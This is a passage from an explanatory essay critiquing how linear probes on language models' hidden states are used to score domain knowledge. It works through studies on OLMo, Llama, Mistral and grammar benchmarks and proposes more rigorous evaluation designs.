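| A | 10 million | 0.02 | 0.5 billion |
| B | 100 million | 0.10 | 1 billion |
| C | 1 billion | 0.40 | 2.5 billion |
| D | 10 billion | 0.80 | 12.5 billion |

Model A ranks first on "efficiency" and Model D ranks last, even though Model A's probe reduces the error by only 1 percent compared with guessing the average and Model D's reduces it by 55 percent.

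By Ozdemir's figures, Llama 2 13B is about 72 times the size of BERT, so BERT has the higher ratio of R² to size whenever its R² is more than 1/72 of Llama's. If Llama's R² is 0.5, BERT needs only about 0.007. A small network with random weights would probably exceed that, since the results for static word vectors showed that names alone partly indicate when people lived. Judged by this ratio, a network that had learned nothing would appear to store knowledge very efficiently.

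A more useful comparison would plot the score against the number of parameters and look for models that no smaller model matches. Mistral 7B's tie with the 13-billion-parameter Llama models is interesting here because their R² is roughly equal, so they can be compared on size alone. The comparison would still need held-out scores and equally careful probing of each model.

### The rough size of an arithmetic answer

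Ozdemir's last comparison uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The regression predicts the answer from the hidden state at the end of each problem. Two versions of Mistral 7B scored higher than the Llama models, and Ozdemir concludes that the Mistral models have more "retrievable encoded knowledge" about such problems and could be prime candidates for fine-tuning on mathematics and logic.

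This stretches the idea of domain knowledge, because a model has to work out the answer to a new word problem from the text and can't look it up in its parameters. A probe might score well because the model has worked out the answer, but it could also score well by picking up the answer's rough size. For example, a problem about a company's annual sales will usually have a larger answer than one about a child's apples.

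*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) shows that a probe can score very high by predicting numbers only roughly. Zhu, Dai and Sui gave Llama 2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the logarithms of the numbers and of the models' answers. The correlations and R² were very high, but at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 percent of the true number. In an early layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions mostly tracked the number of digits.

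Counting digits is enough for an excellent R² on such data. If each length from 2 to 10 digits is equally common, the variance of the number of digits is about 6.67. The numbers of any one length spread over a single unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, with a variance of at most about 0.08 if they are spread evenly on that scale. A predictor that knew only the number of digits would therefore have

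$$R^2 \approx \frac{6.67}{6.67 + 0.08} \approx 0.99$$

Yuchi and colleagues found the same problem with probes for the size of a number. Their probe had an R² above 0.998 on Mistral 7B, but such probes were no better than chance at identifying the larger of two numbers that differed by less than about 15 percent.

Probes can sometimes recover fine-grained estimates of a number as well as its order of magnitude. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) found this when it trained probes to predict how models would continue series of numbers. These probes predicted the model's own answer, which may be wrong, whereas Ozdemir's target was the correct answer.

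To find out what the GSM8K scores reflect, an evaluator could fit a baseline regression that predicts the answer from the numbers written in each problem. The evaluator could also change one number slightly, so that the correct answer changes but the story and the answer's rough size do not, and check whether the probe's prediction changes by the right amount. If Ozdemir used the raw answers, as the post's description suggests, a few problems with very large answers could also dominate the R². Taking logarithms of the answers would prevent this. These tests would not show that Mistral is the better model to fine-tune, which would require fine-tuning both models and comparing them.

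### What a comparable domain score would report

A domain score is much easier to interpret if other researchers can see what went into it. At a minimum, it should come with:

- a definition of the domain, the list of targets, and the rule for choosing and weighting them, with a separate score for each target;
- the number of labeled examples, how the researcher divided them into training and held-out data, and whether related items, such as counties in one state, stayed together;
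- the error in ordinary units and the sample's standard deviation alongside R², with a margin of uncertainty;
- the prompt, layer, token position, length of the hidden state and ridge penalty for each model, and how the researcher chose them;
- scores for baselines that use only the names or the text of the problems, and for a network with random weights.

The individual predictions would be useful too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing such data for AI benchmarks generally, noting that benchmark documentation often doesn't define what is being measured and provides little evidence from individual items. With predictions for each person, a reader could check whether a model's lead comes from one century or one country, or recalculate the scores for a sample with a different spread. Scores for several domains would also allow a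 comparison like the one in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing agree more with one another than with the rest of the 56 it examined.

Evaluators can compute a probe score only for models whose hidden states they can obtain. Buckmann and colleagues knew of no provider of a leading proprietary model that gave access to them. Yuchi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 94 percent of questions correctly, but they had to leave its probe score blank. Developers of closed models can probe them internally, but outside researchers can evaluate them only by what they write. Probe-based rankings of domain knowledge by outside researchers will therefore cover only models with downloadable weights.

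## Whether domain scores agree with other evidence

A measure of a model's knowledge of a subject should rise with the amount of text about that subject in the model's training data. It should also have a known relation to how well the model answers questions on the subject, even if the two don't match exactly. The developers of a few models with downloadable weights have also published the training text, so researchers can check which facts it contains.

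### Questions from inside and outside the training text

*LUMOS* uses one such family, OLMo 2, in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Its "seen" questions are based on passages from the web pages, Wikipedia articles and academic papers in the training text. The researchers identified the people, places and concepts mentioned in these passages and counted how often each name occurs in the whole training text. Another language model then turned the passages into four-option multiple-choice questions. The "unseen" questions concern events after March 25, 2025, too late for OLMo 2 to have learned about them. Some come from RealTime QA, a collection of news questions, and the rest from Wikipedia articles about current events.

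The probe is a logistic regression, a linear classifier whose output is a probability. It reads the hidden state after the model has processed a question together with one possible answer. For each question, it gets the correct answer and one incorrect answer, which is one of the model's own mistakes if it made any and otherwise a random option. The score is the mean probability that the probe gives to the correct answers in the test set:

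$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}\,(q_i, a_i^{+})$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is a question, *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is its correct answer, and *p̂* is the probe's probability that the answer is correct. A probe that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones scores about 50 percent, whereas a model that guesses among four options gets 25 percent right. These are the results when the prompt contains no worked examples:

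| Questions | Measure | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | Model's answers | 75.5% | 79.8% | 83.0% |
| | Probe score | 80.2% | 76.2% | 71.3% |
| Seen, web | Model's answers | 70.1% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| | Probe score | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Unseen, RealTime QA | Model's answers | 33.9% | 38.2% | 43.6% |
| | Probe score | 60.9% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| Unseen, current events | Model's answers | 32.9% | 36.4% | 43.8% |
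| | Probe score | 64.3% | 59.5% | 51.1% |

At every size, the probe scores higher on the seen questions (71 to 83 percent) than on the unseen ones (51 to 64 percent), as a measure of knowledge should.

### Unseen questions that the models had failed

Part of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. A model with older knowledge can easily answer some questions about recent events, for example if the answer is a politician who was already in office. To remove such questions, the researchers had each of the three models answer an open-ended version 11 times, and excluded any question with at least one correct answer among the 33. The seen questions were not filtered this way, so the table compares all kinds of seen questions with unseen questions that the models could not answer. *LUMOS* acknowledges this bias and also gives results without the filter.

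Without the filter, the probe scores 81 to 83 percent on current events, as high as on the seen questions. On RealTime QA it scores only 42 to 56 percent. The models' accuracy still separates unseen from seen material, at 48 to 61 percent on the unfiltered current events and 70 to 83 percent on the seen questions. By this test, accuracy is a more dependable sign than the probe score of what OLMo 2 was trained on.

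The models may have learned enough about the people and places in the news to recognize a plausible answer, which would be a kind of knowledge. Alternatively, the correct options may be worded differently from the incorrect ones, and the probe may have learned that difference from its labels. A classifier given only the text of the options would help distinguish these explanations.

Removing the RealTime QA questions that the models could answer should lower accuracy, but the 7B model got 34 percent right with the filter and 25 percent without it. The two versions probably differ in some other way too. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to the seen questions, or filter neither set.

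### A score that falls while the answers improve

On the seen academic questions, the probe score falls from 80 to 71 percent between the 7B and 32B models, while accuracy rises from 76 to 83 percent. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the larger model encodes less about questions it answers better. The disagreement could come from the metric, the probe or the models.

The metric mixes how well a probe separates correct from incorrect answers with how confident it is. Suppose one probe gives every correct answer a probability of 0.6 and every incorrect answer 0.4. It separates them perfectly but scores only 60 percent. Another gives 0.95 to four fifths of the correct answers and 0.05 to the rest. It gets a fifth of them badly wrong, yet it scores 77 percent:

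$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

A probe's score can't easily be raised by giving every answer a high probability of being correct, because logistic regression trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers normally gives an average probability of one half on its training data. But a probe can score low just because its probabilities are all close to one half.

The researchers chose the layer by AUC but reported the mean probability. Two layers with almost the same AUC can have quite different mean probabilities, so the choice between them could change the score a lot.

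The probe score is unstable, since it can change with the prompt even when the model's accuracy does not. For the names that occur most often in the training text, adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the 32B model's probe score from 72 to 87 percent, but the model answered 92 percent of questions correctly with or without them. The examples also removed the steady decline in probe scores on academic questions, which became 75, 81 and 75 percent for the three model sizes.

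The source of the incorrect answers is a less likely cause. The 32B model makes fewer mistakes, so more of its incorrect answers had to be random options. Those should be easier to reject than answers the model had given, which would tend to raise the larger model's score.

Larger models may encode whether an answer is correct in a less linear form, but the results of a second probe in *LUMOS*, SAPLMA, show no sign that they encode less. SAPLMA uses a small classifier to rate all four options and picks the highest, so its score is ordinary accuracy. It scored 76, 83 and 83 percent on the academic questions, and 83, 84 and 86 percent on the web questions.

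SAPLMA differs from the linear probe in its classifier, prompt and metric, so this comparison can't identify which of them caused the decline. Reporting the AUC of the existing linear probes on the test questions would isolate the effect of the metric. Until then, the decline is better evidence of a problem with the measurement than of a change in what the models know.

### Facts about rarely mentioned names

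The researchers also compared questions about the most frequent names with questions about names that occur exactly once in the training text:

| Names | Measure | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Model's answers | 86.5% | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| | Linear probe | 82.3% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| | SAPLMA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Rare | Model's answers | 53.6% | 60.9% | 68.2% |
| | Linear probe | 84.3% | 82.2% | 84.3% |
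| | SAPLMA | 75.7% | 77.5% | 79.4% |

*LUMOS* highlights the 7B model's results for rare names, where the linear probe scores 84 percent and the model answers only 54 percent correctly. It concludes that the model encodes rare facts but often fails to retrieve them. These two figures are on different scales, however, since the probe compares one correct answer with one incorrect answer while the model chooses among four. Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the facts and guesses the rest. Then

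$$0.536 = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \approx 0.38$$

and on questions with two options, the same model would get 0.38 + 0.62/2 = 69 percent right. About half of the 30-point gap could therefore come from the number of options. The calculation is rough, because a mean probability is not an accuracy and the model's own mistakes are harder to reject than random options. The researchers recognize that the two measures are not directly comparable, and compare how each one ranks the conditions. But this doesn't solve the problem of a linear score that hardly depends on how often a name occurs, or is even lower for frequent names.

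SAPLMA is a better comparison because it chooses among the same four options as the model. It scores 22 points higher than the 7B model's answers for rare names, but only 4 points higher for frequent names. This difference fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that obscure facts are especially hard to recall. At 32B, the lead for rare names shrinks to 11 points, which supports the conclusion in *LUMOS* that larger models express more of what they encode. The linear probe gives weaker support for that conclusion, since its gap on the academic questions disappears partly because the probe's own score falls.

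Some of SAPLMA's lead may come from clues other than stored facts. SAPLMA still scored 49 to 60 percent on the filtered current-events questions, which the models had failed when given no answer options. If the questions about rare names contain the same clues, the scores overstate how many facts about those names the model has stored.

### What changes as a model sees a fact more often

Researchers can also use public training data to follow the same facts as training continues. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied two earlier OLMo models and GPT-J, whose training data is also public. For 24 relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, they counted how often the two names or words in each pair occurred together. For the OLMo models, they did this at eight stages of training, searching about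 2 trillion tokens of text by the last stage.

For each relation, they tried to approximate the model's computation by a single linear map

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

where **s** is the hidden state at "Miles Davis" and **o** is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They did not fit *W* to thousands of labels. They calculated it from how small changes in **s** change **o** in the model itself, averaged over eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit a musician's hidden state and checked whether the model then named a different musician's instrument. The share of successful edits measures how linear the relation is.

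The share of edits that succeeded had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the pairs occurred together, and 0.74 with the model's accuracy on the relation after five worked examples. In OLMo 7B, more than 90 percent of edits succeeded once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether the average reached the threshold early or late in training.

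Merullo and colleagues also used these linear measures to predict how often the second name in a pair occurred in the training text. The predictions were within a factor of ten about 70 percent of the time, roughly 30 percentage points more often than predictions based only on the model's accuracy and answer probabilities. Hidden states can therefore provide information about a model's training that its answers don't.

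But a linear measure can badly underrate what a model knows. OLMo 7B could name a star's constellation 84 percent of the time, although edits for this relation succeeded only 44 percent of the time. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. The correlation across relations also doesn't establish that frequency causes linearity, because relations that come up often, such as countries and their largest cities, may be simpler in other ways too.

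In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe to read the hidden state for a name and predict what share of questions about that person or thing the model would answer correctly. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about some of the names. The predicted scores rose for those names and tended to fall for others. An evaluator would hope for this selective rise, but the probe had learned from the model's own answers rather than from true facts about the names.

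### Parse trees and grammatical judgments

Researchers can also compare a domain score with behavior across many models. The largest such study concerns grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three types of probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including 21 that process text from left to right. Each type recovers a sentence's parse tree, the set of links between words such as a verb and its subject. They scored each probe by the share of links it got right.

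For the behavior, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which one sentence is acceptable and the other is not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They then fitted a regression across the models, with *x* for a model's probe score and *y* for its BLiMP accuracy:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$$

| Type of probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
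|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (distance between words in the tree) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word (which word each word depends on) | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant. Under the first slope, a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links would score only 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that linear probing "does not at all predict" performance on such tests.

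That wording is too strong for 32 models. An adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the data don't rule out a fairly useful relation for that probe. Many of the models also belong to the same families, so they are less informative than 32 unrelated models would be. Accuracy on BLiMP is high across the models, which leaves little variation to predict.

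The more detailed results support the probes less. BLiMP covers 13 grammatical phenomena, and of the 39 combinations of phenomenon and probe, only two were significant, both for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the noun it refers to. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover distances between static word vectors, which don't depend on sentence structure. This probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation between a probe and a test proves little.

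They also looked at individual links that should matter, such as the link between subject and verb when the two sentences in a pair differ in verb agreement. On three of four difficult sets of pairs, the probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models. If either the probe or the model succeeds half the time, their results would match 50 percent of the time even if they were unrelated.

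### Probes trained on a model's own results

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to predict behavior directly, so that developers can check a model's progress during training. Testing a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on six benchmarks took about 47 minutes because the model had to write out its answers. A probe took 3 minutes, not counting the time to train it.

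They had the partly trained model answer each training question eight times and labeled the question with the share of correct answers. With *a<sub>j</sub>* for the *j*th answer to question *q*, and *R* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the probe's target is

$$v(q) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R(q, a_j)$$

The probe has to predict this share from the question alone. When the model had trained for 800,000 steps, a linear probe predicted which new questions the model would usually get right with an average AUC of 0.58, no better than a baseline that used the model's loss. A small transformer that read hidden states from all the layers had an AUC of 0.79. When Liu and colleagues trained this larger probe on the model at 200,000 steps and applied it to the final model, the AUC was still 0.75.

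This doesn't contradict the results for grammar. Agarwal and colleagues compared different models, while these AUCs measure how well a probe ranks questions for one model. A probe can rank questions well by detecting which ones are hard, and hard questions mostly stay hard as training continues. A probe can therefore have a high AUC but still be a poor measure of how much a model knows.

An experiment with deliberate damage shows the difference. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the model's parameters and applied the probe they had trained on the undamaged version:

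| Version of the model | Actual average score | Predicted average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 49.8% | 51.6% | 0.789 |
| Less noise | 45.9% | 50.4% | 0.776 |
| More noise | 29.2% | 45.6% | 0.760 |

With more noise, the model's score fell by 20.5 points, but the probe predicted a fall of only 6. The probe's AUC hardly changed, so it could still rank the questions after the model had lost much of its ability to answer them. Liu and colleagues propose using the probe as an early warning. This seems reasonable, but the probe's predictions would be a misleading measure of what the damaged model knew.

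Predicting a task score also differs from measuring knowledge in a more basic way. Ozdemir's regression is trained on true birth years, whereas these probes are trained on the model's successes and failures. If the model knows an answer but keeps writing it in the wrong format, the label is 0 and a perfect probe predicts failure. The best possible probe of this kind therefore reproduces the task score, including the parts unrelated to knowledge.

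The same is true of Gottesman and Geva's probe. Its predictions correlated with the models' accuracy on questions about new names at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of visits to each name's Wikipedia page. These predictions are useful for deciding when a model should look something up. But the researchers trained the probe to agree with the models' answers, so the correlations can't be evidence that it measures knowledge the answers don't show.

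### When a probe and a task score disagree

If a probe trained on true labels disagrees with a model's answers, the probe may be an invalid measure of knowledge, or it may measure something that can't be seen in the answers. Agarwal and colleagues lean towards the first reading and treat tests such as BLiMP as the standard for judging probes. On the second reading, the probe is useful because its results differ from the answers.

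Noise can also cause a mismatch, even when both measures are valid. Psychologists define a measure's reliability as its correlation with a repeat of itself. With *ρ<sub>x</sub>* and *ρ<sub>y</sub>* for the reliabilities of two measures,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

If the domain score and the evidence it is compared with each have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect relation between them shows up as a correlation of only 0.5. In *LUMOS*, five examples in a prompt could move the linear probe's score by 15 points, so an evaluator should repeat the measurement with other prompts, layers and samples before interpreting any disagreement.

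For grammar, the second reading has good support, at least for probes that judge grammaticality directly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with a very simple linear probe, whose direction is the average hidden state of grammatical sentences minus that of ungrammatical ones. They trained the probe on sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP by comparing how often the probe and the model's probabilities picked the better sentence in each pair. The probe's accuracy ranged from 13 points below that of the probabilities to 7 points above, and it tended to do better in larger models. On some types of sentence, the probe was more accurate in nearly every model, and on others the probabilities were.

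Li and Kim then checked whether the probe was only detecting probability. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. The probe's accuracy on new sentences fell by no more than 3.2 points in any model. They call the probe and the model's probabilities complementary measures, and warn that probabilities alone may underestimate what a model represents about grammar.

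Wang and colleagues' grammaticality probe also correlated only weakly with probability (rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP). An invalid probe would correlate weakly too, but theirs agreed with linguists' judgments more often than the probabilities did. This is evidence that it picks up something real, because those judgments are independent of both the probe and the model's behavior.

For facts, a probe's agreement with the truth is a weaker standard, because a regression can infer a figure that wasn't in the model's training data, as it might with the counties' overdue mortgages. An evaluator needs evidence about the facts that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong. If the model has stored these facts, it should recover many of them when it thinks before answering or when the question is reworded, and it should recover fewer of the facts that both get wrong. Calderon and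 colleagues' encoding tests passed a similar check, since thinking recovered encoded facts much more often than facts that had failed the tests. If a probe's successes don't predict recovery, the case for hidden knowledge is much weaker.

The most direct test would control what the model learns. A researcher could invent several hundred counties, assign each a random population, unemployment rate and average income, and train one copy of a model on descriptions of them. A second copy would get the same names and amount of text, but with the figures shuffled among the counties. The researcher would then train a probe on each copy, using the original figures for some counties as labels, and test each probe on the remaining counties.

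Clues in the names and anything the regressions learned from their labels would help both probes equally. If the scores were the same, the probe would not be measuring what the model had learned about these counties. If the first copy scored higher, and the gap grew with the number of descriptions it had been given, the score would be tracking that knowledge. The researcher could then prompt the first copy for the figures in several different ways to find out how much of the information the probe detects appears in its answers.
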